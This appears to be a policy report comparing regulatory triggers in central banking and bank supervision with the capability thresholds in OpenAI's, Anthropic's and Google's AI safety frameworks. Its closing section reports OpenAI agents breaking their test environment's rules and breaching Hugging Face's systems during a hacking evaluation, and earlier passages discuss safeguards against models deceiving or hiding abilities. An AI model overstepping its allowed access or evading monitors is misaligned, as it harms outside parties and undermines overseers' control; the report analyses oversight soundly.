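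New Zealand's condition resembled the American one in also requiring maximum employment. But unemployment in New Zealand had already fallen to 4.0 percent in mid-2021, when US unemployment was still above 5 percent. The central bank had been expected to raise interest rates in August but held off when the country went into lockdown. The same wording can therefore produce a faster response in one economy than in another.

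The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Reserve Bank of Australia had all spent years with inflation below target, which made them more willing to promise patience and probably slower to believe that inflation had really returned. They might have waited longer than Norway even without a promise, so comparing dates cannot separate the effect of the promises from the effect of past low inflation. Eight cases are far too few to adjust for differences in employment, energy prices, housing and inflation history.

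The inflation peaks are even weaker evidence of how much harm the promises did. The UK moved early but had the highest peak in the table, mainly because of its exposure to gas prices, while Australia moved late and had one of the lowest. This fits the estimates that a few months' delay made only a modest difference to inflation, but the shocks were so unequal that such a small effect would be hard to see.

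In *Tradeoffs over Rate Cycles* (2025), Forbes, Ha and Kose compared periods of rising and falling interest rates in 24 advanced economies from 1970 to 2024. They found that the timing and aggressiveness of rate increases mattered for the balance between inflation and lost output. They also pointed out that the fall in inflation after the pandemic came with unusually little lost output, but that the price level had risen by more than in any episode of the previous four decades. They studied when and how forcefully central banks acted, but not how the banks worded their promises, so their results don't show how much of any delay came from the wording.

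### Capital ratios and failing banks

Bank regulation provides many more cases, because hundreds of banks have been subject to the same rule and most of the outcomes are known. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics accused regulators of letting failing institutions stay open too long. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a set of triggers meant to force regulators to act.

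The indicator is a bank's capital, roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors, or the fund that insures them, bear any. Under the thresholds that applied during the 2008 financial crisis, a bank became "undercapitalized" if its total capital fell below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or if either of two narrower measures fell below 4 percent. It then had to produce a plan for restoring its capital. Restrictions became more severe as its capital fell further. Once a bank's tangible equity, the most solid form of capital, was 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

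Congress later asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), how well the system had worked. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks fell below at least one of the thresholds. Of these, 270 failed, and all 270 failures caused losses to the insurance fund. Only 30 were open and in reasonable health at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the system.

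The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 percent for banks that had not. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Capital lags because it is the last measure to reflect a bank's problems. A property developer falls behind on a loan, the bank waits to see whether the payments resume, and only later does it record a loss that reduces its capital. By then it may be too late to find new investors. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Many also skipped the early stages. Of the banks that went through the process and then failed, 40 percent were already at one of the two lowest levels when the first action came.

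These figures somewhat understate what the triggers achieved. Regulators told GAO that banks held extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and banks that avoided trouble this way are not among the 569. State regulators also found the rule useful when they faced political pressure to keep a failing bank open. But the triggers' main purpose was to prevent losses from failures, and they did poorly at that.

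### Better indicators, slow regulators

GAO then tested whether other information would have given an earlier warning. It took most of its indicators from 1990s studies of bank failures so that it could not pick whatever had worked in the latest crisis. These indicators included earnings, overdue loans, holdings of securities that a bank could sell quickly, and reliance on unstable deposits. GAO added a measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was in a few sectors.

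Overdue loans were the most informative of the indicators for which GAO reported an effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in overdue loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. The same increase in loan concentration raised it to 3.7 percent. In early 2008, the model using all the indicators together estimated an average failure risk over the next year of about 20 percent for the 25 failing banks that the capital triggers had missed, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

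A bank with a 20 percent risk of failure will probably survive, so harsh restrictions on every bank with that score might mostly affect banks that would not have failed anyway. GAO notes that the right threshold depends on how the harm of restricting a sound bank compares with the harm of missing a failing one. A leading indicator is therefore better suited to triggering an inspection or a demand for more capital than to closing a bank.

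Regulators already had much of this information and often did not use it. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before they failed, with a median warning of 631 days. Yet GAO's review of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 found that half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28 percent none until the last 90. Later in the crisis, the share without action until the last 180 days fell to 22 percent.

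The capital trigger was slow, but much of the delay was in deciding to act. Watch lists did not oblige anyone to act, and the capital ratio, which did, fell too late. GAO had found in 1991, the year Congress made capital the trigger, that capital typically lagged a bank's problems, and it called capital a lagging indicator again in 2007.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without prompt corrective action ever beginning, repeating the pattern on a much larger scale. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, and its failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. At the end of 2022 its parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent, which GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes as above the average for banks of similar size. According to the Federal Reserve, which supervised it, the bank had consistently exceeded its capital requirements since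 2017.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules allowed it to leave most of these losses out of its capital ratio unless it sold the securities. Most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw quickly once they heard about the losses. Their withdrawals forced the bank to sell the securities. Leaving out these losses was a more serious flaw in the capital ratio than delay would have been, because they were what led customers to withdraw.

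Examiners raised concerns about the bank's access to cash and its risk management from 2018, and in 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how it tested whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. Federal Reserve officials began an informal enforcement action in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. GAO partly blames the Federal Reserve's internal procedures, which required examiners to consider the number and severity of open concerns but set no threshold for either.

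Signature Bank failed two days later with a similar history. In 2018, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised the bank and runs the insurance fund, made recommendations about the bank's access to cash that were still open in 2023. The FDIC took enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. A working group of regulators considered the idea and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. FDIC officials later cautioned GAO that the factors behind the last crisis may be irrelevant to the next one. Many banks failed in 2008 because of property loans, while Silicon Valley Bank's trouble came from government-backed securities that were safe except for their exposure to interest rates. Federal Reserve officials also wanted to keep their discretion to treat each bank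 differently.

Discretion has a poor record here, however. In both episodes, examiners noticed the problems but mostly chose to wait. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the additional triggers, and it reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures for turning concerns into enforcement actions.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

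International regulators have also tried a leading indicator. Banking crises often follow years in which borrowing grows much faster than the economy, so in 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. National regulators can require banks to build up extra capital during a credit boom and let them use it in a crisis. The standard guide for when to require the extra capital is the credit-to-GDP gap.

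To calculate it, regulators divide total credit to households and non-financial companies by annual GDP, and then compare the ratio with its own long-run trend. They estimate the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values τ that make this sum as small as possible, where y is the ratio in each quarter t:

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ[(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

The first part keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it smooth by penalising changes in its slope. Because credit cycles last much longer than business cycles, the Basel Committee set λ at 400,000, which produces a very smooth trend. Regulators recalculate the trend each quarter using only the data they have so far.

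The gap is the ratio of credit to GDP minus its trend, in percentage points. Under the Basel guide, the extra capital requirement is zero while the gap is 2 points or less, then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10. For example, if credit is 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 154, the gap is 6 points and the suggested requirement is 1.25 percent.

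The latest value of the trend is the least reliable, because the filter has only past data to work with there, whereas in the middle of a series it can also use later data. Without later data, it can't distinguish a credit boom from the start of a permanently higher level of credit. If credit then collapses, recalculating the trend will lower it for the boom years and show that the gap was larger than first estimated.

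In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), Edge and Meisenzahl measured this problem for the US by comparing the gap regulators would have calculated at the time with the gap calculated later from fuller data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. They came mostly from changes in the estimated trend, and much less from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. In the example above, a revision of 6 points would turn a buffer of 1.25 percent into either zero or the maximum of 2.5 percent. Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated that acting on a mistaken gap could reduce lending substantially, although loan interest rates would rise only modestly.

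Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, answered this and other criticisms in *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2014). They argued that regulators need a warning of banking crises, and that the gap can provide one even if its trend later changes, as long as the figure available at the time tended to be high before crises. They found the gap to be a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. They also stressed that it should inform regulators' decisions, not dictate them.

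Edge and Meisenzahl showed that the real-time gap is a poor estimate of the gap that economists will calculate later. It can still be a good predictor of crises, since even an estimate that is always too low can be higher before crises than at other times. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis are right that prediction is the more relevant test for a trigger. But the thresholds of 2 and 10 points came from studying past crises, so the gap's success in those same crises somewhat overstates its predictive power. The large revisions are also a good reason not to let the formula set the buffer automatically, since a modest change in the estimated trend can double the requirement or remove it.

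The ratio can also mislead regulators in a recession. When GDP falls faster than credit, the ratio rises, and regulators who follow the gap may require more capital just when banks need to use what they have. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that regulators should rely on other information when deciding whether to release the buffer.

Banks normally have up to a year to meet a higher buffer, so an indicator must give at least that much warning, plus the time regulators need to collect quarterly data and make a decision. A gap that opens several years before a crisis leaves enough time, even if its level is measured with some error. The capital ratios that trigger prompt corrective action gave six months' warning or less for nearly half of the banks that failed.

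## What AI safety frameworks use as triggers

AI safety frameworks are policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Their thresholds are mostly written descriptions of what a model can do, and the developer judges whether its own model fits them. Bank regulators, by contrast, can calculate a capital ratio or a credit gap from accounts and published statistics.

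The frameworks in force in December 2026 were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI has promised to change its framework, which dates from April 2025. Its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published new thresholds by early December, so the 2025 ones still apply.

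### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

All three developers have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, and two have them for cyberattacks.

| Developer and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
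| OpenAI, Critical | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | No separate threshold |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop them | No separate threshold |
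| Google, level 1 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The developers look at test results and expert opinion. OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, make the final decision on safeguards.

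At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

OpenAI and Google time their tests mainly by releases. OpenAI tests each frontier model, including major agents used only by its own staff, before deployment, and may test earlier if it forecasts a severe risk during development. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release and repeats the assessment if a later version is much more capable. Anthropic also used to test at fixed intervals. Its 2023 policy called for tests every three months, but in 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months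 because teams had been prioritizing the frequency of tests over their quality.

A test before release comes before any harm by outside users, who don't have the model yet, but it lags the capability itself, so a thief or an employee could misuse the model before it is tested. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring safeguards during development: security controls for models with High capability, and a full set of safeguards for those with Critical capability.

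Google comes closest to a formal early-warning threshold. It sets "alert thresholds" that should fire if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If models improve faster, Google may test more often or adjust the alert. It may also adjust the alert if it decides that a model is still far from the critical level. This second kind of adjustment is sensible after a false alarm, but it lets the people who receive a warning postpone the next one.

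OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting Californian and European law, explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This precautionary activation is another way to save time, because it removes most of the confirmation lag. It also suits tests that can rule out a crossing but not confirm one. OpenAI used this reasoning for hacking ability in August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

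Anthropic has one threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and of deception. A developer can measure reliance and access from its own records, without a test that the model might recognise as one. Both could be useful leading indicators, because a company will usually notice that it has given its models more access before it can show that they would abuse it.

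### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

AI that speeds up AI research would make every other threshold harder to manage, because dangerous capabilities would double more times during any given delay. OpenAI calls this danger AI self-improvement and defines two levels of it.

A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place. The Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D", and either of two indicators is enough to establish it:

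- The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The "lagging indicator" is a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI could in principle detect a superhuman research agent by testing it before it had produced any new models, whereas the lagging indicator would appear only after those models had arrived. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. That is a fifth of the normal time, so a normal generation takes about twenty weeks.

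Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework, so if a model crossed the threshold, OpenAI might still have to design the safeguards as well as build them. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

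The lagging indicator also fits poorly with OpenAI's testing schedule. A test before release examines one model, while this indicator concerns the pace of the whole company's research over several months and models. OpenAI gives no schedule for measuring that pace.

### The argument that both fire too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post, argued that neither indicator leaves enough time to respond. A superhuman research agent can already do AI research better than the best people, so finding one gives little warning. The lagging indicator comes even later. The post takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that roughly three years' worth of normal progress would happen before the trigger fired.

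Six months at five times the normal pace produces 2.5 years of normal progress. The post's figure of three years is right only if it also counts progress made while research is speeding up. If the pace rises steadily from normal to five times normal over two months, it averages three times normal, which adds the missing six months of progress.

| Run-up to fivefold pace | Time at fivefold pace | Normal progress before the trigger fires |
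| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 months | 1.25 years |
| None | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 years |

The estimate is therefore reasonable, though it depends heavily on what "several" means and on how gradual the run-up is. In OpenAI's units, six months is six or seven generations of models, at one generation every four weeks. The post also assumes that research stops accelerating at five times the normal pace. Its author considers this unlikely, and further acceleration would make the overshoot larger.

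This delay assumes that OpenAI relies on the lagging indicator alone. Either indicator is enough to set off the trigger, so a superhuman research agent would set it off first if OpenAI recognised the agent as superhuman. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical. The post gives these provisions too little weight. But they help only if OpenAI can tell when a model is approaching a threshold, and the post's criticisms of measurement are stronger on this point.

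OpenAI does not specify a test for a superhuman research agent. It also does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how many months count as "several". Two people looking at the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether either indicator had been met.

To show how poorly researchers measure progress, the post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly AI training is becoming more efficient. The estimate's 95 percent range runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. The post suggests that this uncertainty might hide even a fivefold acceleration. A fivefold change is larger than a threefold range, so the uncertainty is a more serious problem for a threshold set at double the normal pace. Still, an estimate based on a few months of data would be much less certain than one based on years of data.

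Another criticism is that OpenAI evaluates itself. According to the post, the safety report for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for the biological and cyber categories but none for self-improvement. An escape clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To use it, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. For most of these conditions, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

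The post instead proposes halting development when METR's time horizon at 50 percent reliability passes two months, as measured by an independent body. The threshold is two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference will accept. With the time horizon doubling every 3.5 months, this would leave roughly two years to prepare, by the post's estimate.

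Outsiders could check this number, and the trigger would probably fire before a fivefold acceleration. But in May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, some twenty times longer. Someone would have to build many much longer tasks before the trigger could work. The preparation time may also be shorter than the post predicts, because growth at that rate would go from 16 hours to 330 in about 15 months.

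The main argument for a lagging test is that its result is harder to dispute. A model can do well on research tasks and still not speed up research much, because people have to choose the projects and experiments have to wait for computing power. Measured acceleration already reflects these obstacles. Halting development is also so expensive for a company that its leaders will look for reasons to doubt the evidence, and they would find few if new models were arriving every four weeks. The lagging indicator is therefore a reasonable backstop, but it becomes dangerous if the earlier indicator has no agreed test, because the backstop may then be the only trigger that works.

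### How Anthropic and Google define acceleration

Anthropic and Google also combine a test of what AI can do with a test of how fast research is moving.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Can do the work of "any team" of its AI capabilities researchers at about the same cost |
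| Acceleration | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Double the normal pace, observed or expected | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
| What follows | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | Carry out a published safety plan and report on the risks | Judge the risk before public release or high-risk internal use |

For the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

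Doubling here means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, which counts both added hardware and more efficient methods, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since progress also depends on computing power. An earlier version of the policy was unclear about which of the two Anthropic meant, and the company clarified this in April 2026.

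Anthropic's threshold should be met earlier than OpenAI's lagging indicator. Even if Anthropic waited for six months of observed acceleration, AI would have advanced by only one year of normal progress, compared with 2.5 years under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic could act even sooner because the word "expect" in its threshold allows it to act on a forecast. The Federal Reserve's 2020 employment condition did not allow this.

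In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it thought progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that other factors may continue to cancel out the acceleration. This fits the aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it delays the indicator. A shortage of computing power, for example, could hide AI's contribution until the shortage ended, and progress might then speed up with little warning. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

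Google's acceleration level is a purely lagging trigger. It applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has already sped up progress substantially, and Google gives no figure for "substantially". Google's automation level could be triggered earlier because it depends only on what the model can do. But the phrase "any team" in its definition might mean a single team or every team at Google, and AI could probably replace one specialised team long before it could replace them all.

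Google may use data on its own research to judge both levels. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models. This is an advantage over tests for weapons capabilities, where a determined attacker may get more out of a model than the testers did. But it also means that the best evidence is inside the company, where the public cannot see it.

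The three developers also differ in what they must do once a model crosses their thresholds. OpenAI's threshold comes latest but has the strongest stated consequence. Google may continue to develop a model that has crossed its threshold if it considers the security adequate. Since February 2026, crossing Anthropic's earlier trigger has not by itself required the company to stop anything.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

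Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was a standard if-then commitment. As GovAI explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

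The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the company no longer wanted to bind itself to standards that its competitors might ignore. The capability thresholds remain, but the strictest safeguards paired with them are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and it will grade its own progress on them. It must also publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify continuing.

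A few unilateral promises remain in an appendix, and two of them could require Anthropic to delay development:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
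- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must at least match their protections, and will delay development until it does.

Both triggers require all of their conditions to be met, and both depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic says it will often lack. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, so the policy allows an early response, though it seldom requires one.

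The new policy has firmer deadlines for reporting than for safeguards. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The information in each report may be up to 30 days old when published, so it may be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start only once Anthropic has made that determination, so the deadline doesn't shorten the observation or confirmation lags.

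Unlike the old system, regular reports give outsiders evidence even when no model has crossed a threshold. They can also shorten the delay if somebody acts on them, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide what to do about the findings. Outside review is mandatory only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

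### Earlier signs of acceleration

Companies can measure how much research AI is doing before they can measure whether progress has doubled. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company examined Slack messages and other work records and graded its research and development tasks on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

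Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By August, AI led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work had reached level 5.

That is at least a 26-fold increase in six months, or a doubling every five or six weeks. The share cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If it rose by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach about 39 percent in November and 51 percent in February 2027. If the ratio of AI-led work to other work kept growing at the same rate, the share would reach about 67 percent in November and 92 percent in February. These illustrations are not forecasts, but they show how much the share could change between two reports.

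OpenAI's figures rose more slowly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

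OpenAI also surveyed 28 researchers, and Infobae reports that 27 of them would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This comparison is very close to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, but the preferences of 28 people do not show how much more research they produce.

The pace of progress has changed much less. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of an Epoch AI capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 percent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024. If 14 points is the normal pace, Anthropic's doubling would require 28 points a year, and a fivefold acceleration would require 70. Meanwhile, agent time per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of work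 per day.

AI's share of research work and the pace of research can diverge. Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A share of 26 percent gives a factor of 1.35, a doubling requires 50 percent, and a fivefold speedup requires 80 percent. The share could therefore serve as a useful warning, because it rises substantially before the pace doubles, and the speedup grows quickly as the share approaches 100 percent.

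The real relationship is looser, because work that AI leads still takes time and supervision, and AI may also speed up the work that people lead. An earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that computing power also limits progress. If those bottlenecks hold, a trigger based on the share of work that AI leads could give a false alarm, so it would be better suited to starting preparations than to halting development.

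How useful these figures are to the public depends on how often they appear. Claude's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent within the longest interval that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports, so someone who saw the figure only in reports six months apart would have had no reading in between. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. OpenAI published its September and November reports about ten weeks apart. But neither company's framework requires it to keep publishing these figures on a fixed schedule, or sets a value at which it would have to act.

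## What happened when AI models approached the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models that they could not clearly place above or below a threshold. They mostly applied the safeguards anyway rather than wait a long time for proof. The most harmful delay happened because staff saw warnings and did not act on them.

### Biology in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not shown that its models had reached the threshold that required them. The main safeguards were classifiers, which are separate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content and block it. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that it could put them in place at a reasonable cost.

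OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It then treated the models in its GPT-5 series, which began that August, as High.

Anthropic turned on its safeguards as a precaution, at least nine months before a rule requiring proof would have done so. In February 2026 it still could not say definitively whether its models had passed the threshold, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, and the laboratory trial took so long that Anthropic had stronger models by the time it ended.

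Because such trials are slow, newer models may have replaced the one tested by the time the results arrive. A finding that the old model is dangerous is still useful, since its successors are probably dangerous too, but a finding that it is safe provides little evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, shows that quick tests can give conflicting results. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert's score of 22.1 percent on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but none reached the median expert's 42 percent on 108 questions about errors in common laboratory procedures. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is.

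Anthropic's precautionary decision removed the confirmation lag, but an action lag remained for its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover these conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the safeguards were activated. The public learned of the gap in August, when Anthropic published a risk report.

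### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025 OpenAI placed a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below its High threshold for cyberattacks, but expected models to cross it soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, again as a precaution. OpenAI used three kinds of test, covering difficult hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary for the High level but not enough to prove that a model had reached it.

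A dispute followed over which safeguards the High level required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

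OpenAI answered that these protections were necessary only when a High level of hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

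OpenAI's reading made the trigger require two conditions, which can only make it fire later. The added condition, long-range autonomy, was also the harder one to check. OpenAI had no definitive test for it, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That does not prove the new model had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI could not rule it out, and in biology it had treated the same kind of doubt as a reason to act.

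The weakest part of OpenAI's answer is the timing of its clarification. OpenAI explained what the threshold meant in the same document that said its model had not reached it, which gives outsiders little reason to trust the explanation. Since January, a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

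Anthropic held back a model at about the same time, without a formal trigger. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it waited those four months or so on judgement alone. This shows that a developer can act without a trigger, but outsiders could not have known in February what would make Anthropic wait or for how long.

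### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. CyberScoop adds when the behaviour began, and Fortune (2026) dates the events after the breach. An earlier Fortune article (2026) narrows down the date of the breach, which Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July had happened "earlier this week".

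| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-May or earlier | The behaviour that led to the breach began in OpenAI's research systems |
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents breaking the rules of their test environment |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| Week of 13 July | OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent |
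| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another internal alert fired at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI had six or seven weeks between the first observation and the breach, and a little over two weeks from the June alert. Staff traced that alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue, so a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle in June. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

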